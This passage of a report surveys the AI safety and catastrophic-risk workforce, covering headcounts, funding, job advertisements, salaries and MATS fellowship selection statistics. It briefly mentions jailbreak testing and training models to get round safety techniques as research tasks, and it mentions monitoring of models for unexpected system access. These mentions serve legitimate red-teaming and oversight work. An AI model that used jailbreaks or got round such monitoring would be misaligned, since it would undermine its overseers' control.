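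Hilton left out people still training for the field, people working on related problems such as preventing wars between great powers, and engineers whose systems might help safety research but were not mainly designed for it. Hilton also excluded support staff, the relevant group for a generalist who wants to work in operations, and estimated their number separately at about 800. Adding them would triple the total to 1,200, but the 800 is little more than a guess, because the range ran from 2 to 2,357.

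In 2026, 80,000 Hours' *Loss of control* put the number of people working on major AI risks at "a few thousand". The charity accepts that not all of them focus on the risk of power-seeking AI. It thinks McAleese's figure of 1,100 may be too low because he included only organisations that openly describe their work as AI safety. This criticism is a little unfair, since his list includes several broader institutes, but the point about academics is sound. 80,000 Hours gives no breakdown of its own figure, so readers can't check who accounts for the difference.

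The charity uses the number to argue that too few people work on AI risk, and points out that the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental organisation, has 3,000–4,000 employees. The comparison is a bit loose, because the Nature Conservancy's total includes everyone on its payroll, while most counts of AI safety staff are meant to include only people who work directly on the problem. But even if the AI figure were doubled, the field would be small by the standards of environmental work.

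The definition matters most at AI companies. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026) reported about 373 safety staff at four companies, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees, including around 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. Six months earlier, McAleese had put the number at OpenAI at 25, of whom 15 were technical and 10 non-technical. OpenAI may have hired some safety staff in between, but hardly enough to explain an eightfold difference.

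More likely, McAleese looked for teams working full-time on research, whereas a company can describe many other jobs as safety work. An engineer who trains a chatbot to refuse requests for weapon designs is both improving a product and making it safer, as is somebody who bans abusive accounts. Whether to count either as a safety researcher is largely a matter of choice, and at OpenAI that choice could change the headcount by more people than most nonprofits in the field employ.

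### Biosecurity and multi-risk research

Biosecurity does not seem to have a comparable headcount. One would be harder to make than for AI safety, because much ordinary public health work is useful against an extreme pandemic. An epidemiologist who tracks influenza for a government might never have heard of existential risk, yet would be essential in an outbreak that threatened civilisation. Including everyone like this would make the count very large, but limiting it to specialists in engineered pandemics would leave out most of the people who would have to respond to one.

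Funding gives a rough idea of the size of the specialist part. In 2025 Coefficient Giving committed less than a fifth as much to biosecurity as to AI safety. But it is only one funder, and some of the biosecurity money may pay for equipment and laboratory work, so the number of jobs can't be inferred from the amount.

Nobody seems to have counted multi-risk researchers either, or added up their budgets. The known organisations are very small. CSER's staff list had 18 full-time people, ten of them in research, and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute had a core team of one. With only a handful of such university centres, there are probably dozens of specialist researchers rather than hundreds. McAleese's method also counts only some of the staff at these places. He counted three people at CSER, presumably because most of its staff work on other risks, and the rest appear in no count.

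### Nuclear risk: fewer funders and fewer posts

Nuclear policy has no headcount, but its funding is much better documented. Gross's 2026 commentary, *The Quiet Erosion of Nuclear Expertise in an Age of Competing Crises*, puts philanthropic funding for nuclear risk reduction at $40–50 million a year. If organisations spend $200,000 a year per employee, including overheads, this funding would pay for 200 to 250 people. That figure is only a rough guide to the scale, because the true cost per person is unknown and some of the money goes on meetings and travel.

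Most jobs in nuclear risk are probably in government. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy* puts the US federal budget for arms control, safeguards and threat reduction at about $2.3 billion a year, roughly 50 times what philanthropists provide. A count like McAleese's, which covers charities and think tanks, would therefore miss most of the people who work on nuclear risk.

The field has lost much of its philanthropic funding. The American MacArthur Foundation gave it roughly $100 million between 2015 and 2020. According to the foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024), it then ran a final three-year programme worth about $30 million and left the field in 2024. It had been the largest foundation still funding it.

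Sources disagree about how big a loss this was. Gross puts MacArthur's share at about 30% of all philanthropic funding, while Giving What We Can's *Longview Philanthropy* says its departure cut the total in half. Both could be right for different years. The forecasting question *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues* lists totals from a database of peace and security grants, which rose to $83.7 million in 2018 and fell to $33.5 million in 2020 and $27.2 million in 2021. MacArthur's $100 million averages almost $17 million a year, which is about a third of the mean annual total for 2016 to 2021 but half of the 2020 total. The database may also have been missing some grants for the last years.

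The effect was easier to see for individual employers. Tierney, of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation in Washington, told supporters that the organisation would lose $335,000 a year, perhaps the cost of two or three staff. Evaluators hired by the MacArthur Foundation interviewed grantees and other experts until July 2024. Nearly half of the ten organisations that had received money to keep the field's main institutions going had found at least some replacement funding, but most still worried about how they would carry on.

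In the same evaluation, a few grantees reported that women and people of colour who had recently entered the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. The evaluators did not count departures, so this is only an impression, but it is consistent with their finding that the field had had the same leaders for decades and that newcomers found it hard to get established.

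Other donors had planned to fill the gap. *Here's the funding gap that gets me the most emotionally worked up*, a post on an effective altruism forum, reports that the Future Fund, which depended on Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency fortune, was going to provide about $10 million a year. That money disappeared when his business collapsed. Open Philanthropy chose to focus on AI and biosecurity, and Longview Philanthropy, which had already hired specialists to give the money away, had only about $500,000 for nuclear policy in 2023.

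A partial recovery began in 2025. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, now the largest private funder in the field, organised a group of donors who pledged up to $10.2 million (Carnegie Corporation, 2025). Carnegie Corporation's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) reports nearly 500 applications and $5.44 million in grants to 12 projects. The funders had wanted to support far more. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* values the promising proposals at over $68 million, more than 12 times the amount awarded.

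On the same day, Carnegie Corporation (2026) announced $8.2 million for 20 organisations. The two sums overlap, because eight of the 20 grants, worth about $3 million, were Carnegie's contributions to the shared projects. The new money therefore totalled around $10.7 million. Some of it will pay for training, including $320,000 for a fellowship that prepares people for careers in nuclear and international security.

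Government posts have also become less secure. In March 2025, Congress moved $185 million from a nonproliferation programme to one that builds and maintains US nuclear weapons (Hinderstein, 2025). The following month, the Arms Control Association's *Who Will Lead the Effort to Reduce the Nuclear Threat?* (2025) described layoffs at the Department of Energy and a plan to merge two State Department bureaus that work on arms control and nonproliferation. The association campaigns for arms control and was appealing for donations at the time, but the cuts it described were actual government proposals and decisions.

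When a treaty ends, a type of job can disappear. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Gross points out that inspections under New START and earlier treaties had trained generations of inspectors and analysts. If the two governments negotiate a new agreement in ten years, many of the people who know how to verify one may have retired.

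### People outside the field who could do its work

Headcounts of current staff leave out people who have the skills to join the field but work elsewhere. In March 2026, Schons, Bermejo and colleagues looked for such people in consultancies that sell machine-learning services to other companies (*How much technical talent is there?*, 2026). Coefficient Giving, which wants more people to work on AI safety, paid for the study.

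The researchers screened 2,121 organisations and found 403 that offered relevant services. Together these employed about 3.27 million people, most of whom had nothing to do with machine learning. To find those who did, the team assessed LinkedIn profiles using keywords and language models, after testing both methods on 585 profiles that two people had rated by hand. Their median estimate was 1,121 highly technical researchers, with an 80% interval of 252 to 3,165.

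That is about one employee in every 2,900, and people that rare are hard to identify. On the test profiles, the final method recognised 79% of the qualified people and wrongly accepted 7.4% of the others. Among 3.27 million employees, that error rate would produce about 240,000 false matches, so the researchers had to build in assumptions about how common real experts were. The final estimate depends heavily on those assumptions. When they tried the method on Anthropic, which had 2,000 employees, it found only nine machine-learning researchers. They rightly called this implausible and attributed it to assumptions designed for consultancies and to missing data.

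The experts were also concentrated in certain firms. The 81 firms that almost certainly had at least one expert accounted for 79% of the total, while the researchers found none at 126 others. A funder would therefore need to choose a firm carefully and, at the biggest companies, find the right team among tens of thousands of people.

Schons and colleagues also gave some firms a three-day work trial. They approached 97 firms, 57 of which were not among the 403 consultancies they had identified. Twenty applied, and they invited eight. The task was to extend a method for making an AI model forget selected information and fit it into an existing set of tests. Three firms scored over 90% and earned a full recommendation for technical AI safety work, two earned a conditional one, and three failed. Their prices ranged from nothing to $350 an hour.

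Five passes out of eight is encouraging, but the firms had volunteered and already been selected once, so we can't estimate from this result what share of the estimated 1,121 people would pass. It shows that some companies outside the field can do a demanding piece of its engineering at short notice.

AI agents running on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored only 30–40% on the same task. Those models date from the summer of 2025 and agents have improved greatly since, so the researchers' conclusion that AI could not replace the consultants may already be out of date.

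Even the best consultancies wanted someone else, such as a senior alignment researcher, to set the research's goals and direct it. Hiring them would add engineers to a project that already had a leader, but would do little to ease the field's shortage of people who can lead projects, which employers discuss in the interviews covered later. Small firms also often lacked spare staff, and large ones wanted contracts above a minimum size.

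## Job advertisements: roles, qualifications, contracts and pay

Job advertisements show what a post pays, how long it lasts and which qualifications the employer wants. These terms vary widely, and in 2026 a researcher in England could earn about £38,000 at a university centre or more than £250,000 at an AI company.

### Posts at the Cambridge centre

CSER advertised at least five jobs between May 2025 and June 2026, all of them fixed-term. The University of Cambridge's *Research Associate (Fixed Term)* (2025) offered £37,174 to £45,413 for 12 months' work on how AI might affect biological risk. A donation paid for the post, and the researcher would answer a list of questions drawn up with senior colleagues.

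A year later, the University of Cambridge's *Research Associate (Fixed Term)* (2026) offered a salary of £37,694 to £46,049 for research on environmental catastrophes. Funding from the Grantham Foundation ends on 30 September 2028, about two years after the interviews. This researcher would have more freedom to develop a research agenda.

Both posts required a doctorate, but CSER was flexible about the subject. It would consider population health or engineering for the first post, and economics, anthropology or the physical sciences for the second. Candidates also needed some connection with the topic. For the biological post, they had to show they could critically read technical policy documents on AI and biology.

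In another case, the doctorate affected only the grade of the appointment. The University of Cambridge's *Research Assistant/Associate in EvEx (Fixed Term)* (2026) advertised a post on a project that helps public servants find and use research. Someone with a PhD would start as a research associate, on the same scale as the environmental researcher. Someone still waiting for the degree would start as a research assistant, on £31,236 to £35,608, and move up to research associate once it was awarded.

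CSER has sometimes been more flexible. The University of Cambridge's *Research Associate in AI risk and foresight (Fixed Term)* accepted experience of in-depth research in government, industry or a charity instead of a PhD. The advertisement is undated but probably several years old, because its job number is far lower than those on 2026 advertisements.

The most senior of the five posts was for a lecturer on the new master's degree. The University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience (Fixed Term)* (2025) offered £47,389 to £59,966. Candidates needed a PhD, evidence of excellent teaching and the potential to do internationally recognised research. CSER initially had money for only three years, whereas an assistant professor in the United States is often on the way to a permanent job. The university later moved the deadline from 18 January to 8 February 2026 without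 giving a reason.

### The 80,000 Hours job board

Staff at 80,000 Hours look for vacancies that could help reduce the biggest risks and list them on a public job board. *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (80,000 Hours, 2025) reports an average of 63 AI jobs a month in 2023 and 105 in 2024. Most were for people with one to nine years' experience, and few were for beginners. The staff had become better at finding vacancies, which may explain some of the growth.

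In *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, Zurek (2026) analysed the board's AI safety and security postings from March 2023 to March 2026. If the two counts used the same definition, the board has listed about 120 such jobs a month since the start of 2025. The board's staff tag each posting with the main skills it requires, and Zurek counted the tags. The table shows the three most common tags for each kind of employer. The percentages can add up to more than 100 because many postings have several tags.

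| Employer | Postings | Most common | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 645 | Information security, 49% | Software engineering, 39% | Research, 37% |
| Nonprofits | 440 | Research, 47% | Policy, 30% | Outreach, 21% |
| Public institutions | 386 | Policy, 55% | Research, 48% | Software engineering, 24% |
| Universities | 229 | Research, 86% | Policy, 22% | Information security, 20% |
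| All postings | 3,654 | Research, 43% | Policy, 24% | Software engineering, 21% |

The four groups cover fewer than half of the postings, because Zurek left many organisations, especially small companies, unclassified. The UK AI Security Institute alone placed 215 of the 386 postings from public institutions. At the other public institutions, only 12% of jobs required software engineering.

AI companies asked for information security skills, which are needed to stop people from stealing a model or tampering with it, in nearly half of their postings. Other employers did so in about 12% of theirs. But 80,000 Hours chose the postings and assigned the tags, and its staff leave out most of the jobs at AI companies, such as those in sales, so these figures don't show what share of new staff work on security. They do suggest that a security engineer has a good chance of finding relevant work at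 an AI company, especially since about two-fifths of the security postings also required software engineering.

Zurek also looked at 349 leadership jobs, identified by words such as "director" and "head" in the title. Just over half required management skills and only 9% required research. She concluded that turning researchers into leaders was probably the wrong approach. The evidence is weak, because the tags record only the most important skills and she grouped directors of operations with directors of research. A research team may still need a leader who can judge its work.

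### What people in each role do

Research engineers build and run experiments on AI models. Anthropic's advertisement for a *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* gives the example of testing the company's own safety techniques by training a language model to get round them. Another task is writing software to test jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards). Anthropic wanted significant engineering experience, some experience of AI research and some familiarity with AI safety. It told candidates that they did not need formal qualifications, but also required a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience, so anyone without a degree would need good work to show instead.

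Employers can ask for more conventional qualifications when the subject is biology. Empllo's *Biological Safety Research Scientist*, a copy of an AI company's advertisement, lists a PhD in a subject such as virology or biochemistry as its first requirement. The scientist would test what AI models can do and look for weaknesses in their safeguards.

The UK AI Security Institute advertised for a *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio* to study specialised models that can, for example, design proteins. Applications closed in September 2026. Candidates needed an unusual combination of hands-on experience with such models, practical machine-learning skills and enough biology to judge whether a result on a computer would also work in a laboratory. The institute did not list a doctorate as a requirement.

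Some biosecurity jobs involve more planning than research. SecureBio advertised for an *NAO Head of Biosecurity Response* to decide what to do if its monitoring detected an unfamiliar pathogen. This person would plan whom to call and how to explain an uncertain result, run exercises, and lead the response in a real emergency. SecureBio wanted at least five years' experience in emergency response, public health preparedness or biosecurity.

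Policy analysts study what governments and companies should do about AI and explain their conclusions to decision-makers. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a think tank, employs lawyers for this work. Its *(Senior) Research Scholar* post (2026) involved legal research, and a version for specialists in EU law also included advising people involved in European regulation. RAND's AI policy residents can come from a wider range of backgrounds. It accepted a bachelor's degree in certain fields with eight years' relevant experience, but preferred a higher degree.

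"Research manager" can mean two different jobs, so applicants cannot judge seniority from the title. In the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Biosecurity Research Manager*, an early-career post in London, the manager guides 8 to 12 fellows and comments on their drafts, methods and plans. In the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *International Strategy Research Role OR Research Manager*, the manager leads a policy team.

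Security specialists protect an organisation's systems, and many do no research on AI risk. According to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board, Epoch AI's specialist would manage IT systems and decide who has access to what, while Gray Swan, a security company that tests AI models, wanted an engineer to design security controls and respond to incidents.

Operations staff keep an organisation running. The *Operations Coordinator/Associate* job at a large grantmaker, listed on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board, involved improving office systems and the way staff work. Chiefs of staff do more varied work for one senior person. In *Scaling organisations making AI go well career review*, one describes leading an important hiring round and drafting public statements, which left the chief executive free to work on strategy. The role suits generalists who are happy for someone else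 to get most of the credit.

Grantmakers decide which projects to fund and how much to give them. According to Coefficient Giving's advertisement *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, which closed in May 2026, they also look for gaps in the field, find people to start new organisations and help existing ones grow. On average, each is responsible for more than $10 million a year. Candidates had to know the field and be comfortable with probabilities, but most did not need technical expertise. Even in biosecurity, many of the most effective grantmakers had come from other subjects. The more specialised posts had stricter requirements; the China specialist, for example, had to be fluent in Mandarin.

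### Pay, contracts and the right to work

The table gives the terms of a selection of these posts.

| Post | Annual pay | Contract | Place and eligibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental risk researcher, University of Cambridge | £37,694–£46,049 | Until September 2028 | Cambridge; right to work in the UK |
| Assistant professor, University of Cambridge | £47,389–£59,966 | Three years | Cambridge; right to work in the UK |
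| Biological models scientist, AI Security Institute | £65,000–£145,000 | No end date given | Mostly London; high security clearance |
| Alignment research engineer, Anthropic | $350,000–$500,000 | No end date given | San Francisco; visa help for most candidates |
| AI policy resident, RAND | $110,900–$183,300 | Three years, renewable | US; citizenship preferred |
| Research scholar, LawAI | $100,000–$175,000 | One year | US |
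| Head of biosecurity response, SecureBio | $130,000–$170,000 | Full-time employee | Massachusetts or Washington; visa help |
| Security specialist, Epoch AI | $125,000–$155,000 | Full-time | Remote |
| Operations associate, large grantmaker | $124,000–$143,000 | Full-time | San Francisco or Washington |
| Grantmaker, Coefficient Giving | $151,800–$319,500 | No end date given | Remote in many countries |

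Pay depends more on the type of employer than on how closely the work concerns existential risk. In England, where the comparison is clearest, the lowest salary at the AI Security Institute is about 40% higher than CSER's top offer for a research associate. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science, London* (2026) offered £250,000 to £270,000, more than five times the top of the CSER scale. These jobs need different skills, so few people could choose freely among all three. But a computer scientist with a doctorate and an interest in policy might be able to, and would earn far less at the university.

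A similar gap exists between funders and the organisations that depend on grants. IAPS's *Institutional Resilience Researcher* offered $60,000 to $70,000 for research associates and up to $200,000 only for senior researchers. Coefficient Giving's most junior grantmakers would start on at least $151,800, including a retirement contribution. The two jobs require different amounts of experience, and IAPS would hire in most countries, including cheaper ones. Even so, a policy researcher in Washington could have a strong financial reason to become a grantmaker. Outside the US and UK, Concordia AI's *Researcher, AI x Biosecurity* offered $76,000 to $108,000 in Beijing.

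Short contracts are common in research, even where the pay is good. LawAI advertised one-year scholar posts and referred people who wanted longer jobs to its other vacancies. IAPS offered its institutional resilience researcher a one-year contract, possibly followed by a permanent job. In IAPS's *Frontier Security Researcher/Senior Researcher*, the extension depended on performance and the organisation's needs. The Future of Humanity Institute similarly used short contracts to try people out, although exceptional candidates at IAPS could negotiate a permanent job from the start.

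The *Special Projects Manager/(Senior) Associate* post at IAPS, which paid $86,000 to $165,000, was permanent from the start, as were the jobs on its international strategy team. A generalist there could therefore have had more job security than some researchers.

Citizenship and clearance rules matter most in government. The AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and will sponsor their visas, according to its *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. Non-technical staff must meet civil service nationality rules, under which Commonwealth citizens and permanent residents are eligible.

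But the vetting for a particular job can exclude people whom the general policy allows. The biological models scientist had to pass two levels of vetting, and the higher one typically requires about ten years' residence in the UK. *Research Scientist*, the AI Security Institute's 2025 advertisement for a similar post, described this higher clearance as "largely restricted to UK nationals". A foreign virologist who moved to London three years ago would probably need to apply for a different job at the institute.

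American employers outside government set their own rules on citizenship and visas. RAND preferred but did not insist on applicants who could get a US security clearance, which requires citizenship. SecureBio would sponsor a visa for its head of response, but not for the job in *Metagenomics Scientist*, an advertisement that closed four months later. Applicants therefore cannot assume that an employer has the same policy for every job.

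### Internal safety teams and outside auditors

AI companies may soon need more people to check their models. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post from December 2026, reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the White House that by 31 December they will form internal teams and hire external auditors to monitor model safety. They also agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The controls are meant to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", which seems like work for engineers who know security and monitoring.

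It is too early to say how many jobs will follow. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the promises are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies had only four weeks between the announcement and the first deadline, while CSER kept its environmental post open for eight weeks before interviewing anybody. Companies can move faster than universities, but they will probably have to staff the first teams largely with existing employees.

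The effect on auditors could be greater. In McAleese's 2025 count, METR and Apollo Research had about 50 technical staff between them. The two groups would need to recruit or put other work aside if several of the six companies chose them as auditors. If the companies chose accountancy or cybersecurity firms instead, many of the new jobs would be at employers that most people do not associate with existential risk.

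### Four applicants, four vacancies

The example below matches four imaginary people to advertisements from 2025 and 2026, all of which have now closed.

The physicist has a doctorate, writes computer simulations and can work in the UK, but has never studied the environment or AI. The lawyer is an American with a law degree and 12 years in a federal agency. The epidemiologist has a doctorate and has spent eight years investigating outbreaks for a British health agency, where she leads a small team. The operations manager has run a charity's programmes for seven years and reports their results to donors, but knows little about AI safety.

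| Applicant | Vacancy | Requirements met | Requirements missing or still to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicist | Environmental risk researcher, University of Cambridge | Doctorate in a technical field | Research interest in the global effects of environmental problems |
| Government lawyer | Senior research scholar, LawAI | Law degree; long federal experience | Proof of legal research skills |
| Epidemiologist | Head of biosecurity response, SecureBio | Advanced degree; five years' experience; outbreak investigation; team leadership | Contacts in US agencies; knowledge of the US public health system |
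| Operations manager | Impact analyst, MATS | Project management; clear communication | Strong data analysis; familiarity with AI safety |

The physicist has the right degree and might fill the gap fairly quickly, for instance by simulating how a volcanic eruption would affect harvests. Anthropic's research engineer post pays far more but would be harder to get. Experience with large simulations might count as research engineering, but the physicist has not contributed to any AI research.

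The lawyer is probably the best match. LawAI required a law degree or a relevant graduate degree for its *Senior Research Scholar* role, and was prepared to pay above its usual range to people with over a decade in federal agencies. Someone who has mostly handled court cases might still need a research paper to show. The main drawback is that the lawyer might have to leave a permanent job for a one-year contract. RAND's three-year residency would be more secure. Few other openings are specifically for lawyers, as only 44 of the 3,654 postings Zurek analysed had a legal tag.

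The epidemiologist has most of the experience that SecureBio wanted, but she gained it outside the United States. SecureBio asked for existing relationships in American biosecurity and public health agencies, because the head of response might need to reach the right official within hours. A visa would not give her those contacts. CSER's 2025 post on AI and biological risk accepted doctorates in population health and did not require American contacts, but it paid much less and lasted only a year. The AI Security Institute's post on biological models would be a poor match because she has never worked with such models.

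The grantmaker's operations post would suit the operations manager better than MATS's *Impact Analyst* (2026), although MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, welcomed project managers and operations analysts. The analyst would have to estimate how much difference the programme made to its fellows' careers, which is much harder than reporting results to donors. A list of fellows' later jobs would not show this, because good fellows might have succeeded without MATS. MATS offered $140,000 to $185,000, and the top of the grantmaker's pay range is slightly above the bottom of that range.

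The four have any degrees required, but they have gaps in subject knowledge, analytical skills or professional contacts. An outsider who looked only at the educational requirements could easily overlook these gaps.

### What advertisements miss

Copies of advertisements can be wrong. One website that reposted LawAI's vacancy listed the one-year job as permanent and gave the maximum salary as $154,000 instead of $175,000. AI wrote the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's summary of the grantmaker's operations job, so its details may also be less reliable than the employer's own.

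The number of advertisements also differs from the number of jobs. Coefficient Giving used a single advertisement to recruit for several teams at four levels of seniority. Zurek points out that an employer may also post the same vacancy more than once, or advertise to collect names without a particular job to fill.

Many jobs are never publicly advertised. Zurek notes that employers fill some in closed hiring rounds, and expects senior posts to be especially under-represented on the job board. 80,000 Hours often hears from employers who want people with decades of experience but may not advertise for them. A senior official who checked only the board might therefore underestimate the field's demand for experienced people.

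Personal contacts can help even when a job is advertised publicly. In *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*, Coefficient Giving offered $5,000 to anyone who referred a successful candidate. SecureBio offered up to $5,250 in stages, including $100 if the candidate reached a long interview and a final $3,000 only if the new employee was still there after three months. These rewards show that employers value introductions, but not how many people they hire through them. Referral schemes can also bring in strangers whom the employer would never have found.

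Some jobs are created for a particular person rather than advertised as vacancies, as when a grantmaker finds a founder for a new organisation. Someone with the right experience but no connection to the field might never hear about such a job.

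## Admission and hiring records: how many apply and how they are chosen

The best admission records come from fellowships, especially MATS, which chose about 120 fellows from about 2,200 applicants in its summer 2026 round. Its data show where selectors reject most applicants and how hard it is to tell whether a programme has chosen the right people.

### The main fellowships

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security) matches fellows with mentors from AI companies, nonprofits and government institutes. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, runs a similar fellowship called Astra. Anthropic's fellows work on projects that the company's researchers propose. The table gives recent terms for all three, from MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* and Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*.

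| Fellowship | Length | Weekly stipend | Place | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 12 weeks | $1,600 | Berkeley or London | Technical AI safety, AI governance, security, biosecurity |
| Astra | 5 months | About $1,940 | Berkeley | Technical AI safety, AI strategy and governance |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | $3,850 | Berkeley, London or remote | Technical AI safety and security |

MATS pays the least in cash, but it also provides housing, travel and weekday meals. Its stipend rose from $15,000 in total for the summer 2026 programme to $19,200 for the one that starts in January 2027. Technical fellows at Astra and Anthropic can also spend about $15,000 a month on computing power, which few people could afford on their own.

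MATS says it planned for 120 fellows in summer 2026 and has since moved to three rounds a year. If the other rounds are as large, it will train about 360 people a year, more than half the number of technical AI safety staff McAleese counted in 2025. Anthropic says it has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025.

None of the three programmes requires experience in AI safety, and Anthropic does not ask for a doctorate or published papers. But according to a copy of Anthropic's advertisement, its fellows must have or obtain their own permission to work in the United States, Britain or Canada, while MATS arranges American visas.

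Astra is also a way to meet funders, since 13 of the 34 mentors listed for its strategy and governance stream work at Coefficient Giving. That stream suits people who already know the field, because Constellation asks for "strong familiarity with catastrophic risks from AI" in *Astra Fellowship Strategy and Governance Stream*.

GovAI runs seasonal fellowships on AI policy. Besides its research track, it has an applied track for other kinds of project, such as organising an event (*Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track*). Another fellowship, in Washington, focuses on how the American political system makes AI policy and is open to both beginners and experienced professionals from nearby fields (*DC Winter Fellowship 2027*).

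The Existential Risk Alliance (ERA) covers a wider range of risks. Its summer fellows have worked on nuclear war, climate change and biosecurity as well as AI. Each fellow does an independent project with an outside mentor and a research manager.

### From 2,203 applicants to 126 offers

The fullest record of any fellowship's admissions is MATS (2026), an unsigned collection of 31 analyses dated 10 May 2026. It appears to be internal work. It draws on anonymised applications, test results and mentors' ratings, and recommends changes to the next round. A technical note mentions a file used to instruct Anthropic's coding assistant, so an AI model probably did part of the analysis.

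MATS's public pages confirm the outline. MATS's *Summer 2026* gives the same numbers of fellows and mentors and describes a general application followed by tests and interviews. MATS also tells applicants that it selects about 4–7% of them. Only the unsigned analysis gives the numbers at each stage.

The process had three stages:

1. Applicants described their background and motivation and chose one or more of five tracks, such as empirical research (experiments on AI models) or policy. A language model screened out those who clearly fell below a minimum standard.
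2. A language model marked the remaining applications against a set of criteria. On the empirical track, a formula combined the marks into a single score, which largely decided who advanced.
3. Applicants chose particular "streams", each led by one or more mentors with a shared research agenda. Mentors set tests, held interviews and ranked the people they wanted. MATS then made offers.

MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives these totals:

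| Point reached | People | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the third stage | 804 | 36.5% |
| Received a test or interview, or a ranking | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

The first screen removed only about one applicant in ten. Second-stage marking removed 1,187 people, far more than any other step. If an applicant failed at that point, a mentor had probably never read their application. The other 63 people mentors ranked went on a waiting list.

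#### Why the third stage has several totals

The figure of 804 people at the third stage covers all tracks and comes from a field that records the furthest stage each person reached. Other parts of the analysis give about 600 or 791, but those figures cover only the empirical track. The 600 is a rough count of the people on that track who got through on their score, and the recorded number is 638. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* gets 791 by including everyone who had chosen the empirical track and applied to at least one stream. That looser definition gives 1,059 across all tracks.

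Some of the extra people probably came in by other routes. According to MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, 14 applicants advanced for excellent coding-test results and 133 because a language model had recommended them for particular streams. Their total of 147 is close to the gap of 153 between 638 and 791, but the analysis doesn't reconcile the totals, and some people on the empirical track may have advanced through a second track instead. The 804 is the better figure for how many applicants advanced, but most checks of the score use 791.

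### How the score worked

The formula for the empirical track was:

Score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution was itself a weighted average of machine-learning engineering (50%), software engineering (30%) and mathematics (20%). The formula also counted the research mark in full if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the streams, at 85% if it was in a neighbouring field and at 60% if it was in a distant one.

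Take the physicist from the previous section, and suppose that each mark is out of 4. The physicist is an outstanding researcher (4) in a distant field, so the research mark falls to 4 × 0.60 = 2.4. Good software engineering (3), excellent mathematics (4) and little machine learning (1) give a technical mark of 0.50 × 1 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.20 × 4 = 2.2. With 3 for soft skills, the score is:

0.50 × 2.4 + 0.35 × 2.2 + 0.15 × 3 = 2.42

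That is just below 2.46, the average for the 791. With directly relevant research of the same quality the physicist would have scored 3.22.

A good project in a neighbouring field could therefore help more than a lot of engineering practice. If the project led the language model to classify the physicist's research as adjacent, the score would rise by 0.50, to 2.92. Raising the machine-learning mark from 1 to 3 would add only 0.35.

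The weights were about right for predicting mentors' choices. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* compares them with weights fitted to those choices afterwards, which did only slightly better. Machine-learning engineering added nothing to the fitted version, although it had the largest original weight of the three technical skills. Mentors whose streams study the inside of AI models favoured mathematics and research skills, while those whose streams work on AI control favoured software engineering and soft skills, so a single score was bound to suit some of them badly.

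### Did the score pick the right people?

The analysis uses AUC (area under the curve) to measure how well scores predict success. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and an AUC of 1 means every success outscored every failure.

Among everyone on the empirical track, the score had an AUC of 0.82 for predicting whom mentors would rank. But this figure is partly circular, because most people with low scores never reached a mentor. Among the 791 who had applied to a stream, the AUC was 0.68, which means that a randomly chosen person whom mentors ranked would have a higher score than a randomly chosen person whom they did not rank about two times in three.

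Mentors ranked 29% of the people in the top fifth of scores, but only about 2% (22 of 1,010) of those in the bottom three-fifths. This shows only that mentors tended to agree with the score. It was too early to judge whether the people they chose would do good research, because the fellows had not yet started work in May 2026.

#### The coding test

In earlier rounds, applicants took a commercial coding test, CodeSignal, and mentors later rated the fellows on their research, subject knowledge and commitment to AI safety. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports the correlations between test scores and ratings for three rounds. A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores and ratings ranked the fellows in exactly the same order, and zero would mean no relationship.

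| MATS round | AUC for admission | Correlation with mentors' ratings | Fellows compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.71 | −0.11 | 57 |
| 8 | 0.70 | −0.18 | 70 |
| 9 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 71 |

Test scores predicted who got in but not who did well. Reviewers could see the scores in these rounds, which would help explain the link with admission. The analysis recommends giving the test less weight or dropping it.

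That recommendation may go too far, because we can compare test scores with ratings only for people who got in. Suppose that a fellow's performance depends equally on coding and research judgement, each marked out of 10, and that the programme requires a combined mark of at least 14. One fellow scores 10 for coding and 4 for judgement, another scores 7 for each, and a third scores 4 and 10. Their mentors rate them equally. Among these fellows coding seems to make no difference, even though it accounts for half of performance. The relationship would have been visible if mentors had also rated the work of rejected applicants who were poor at both.

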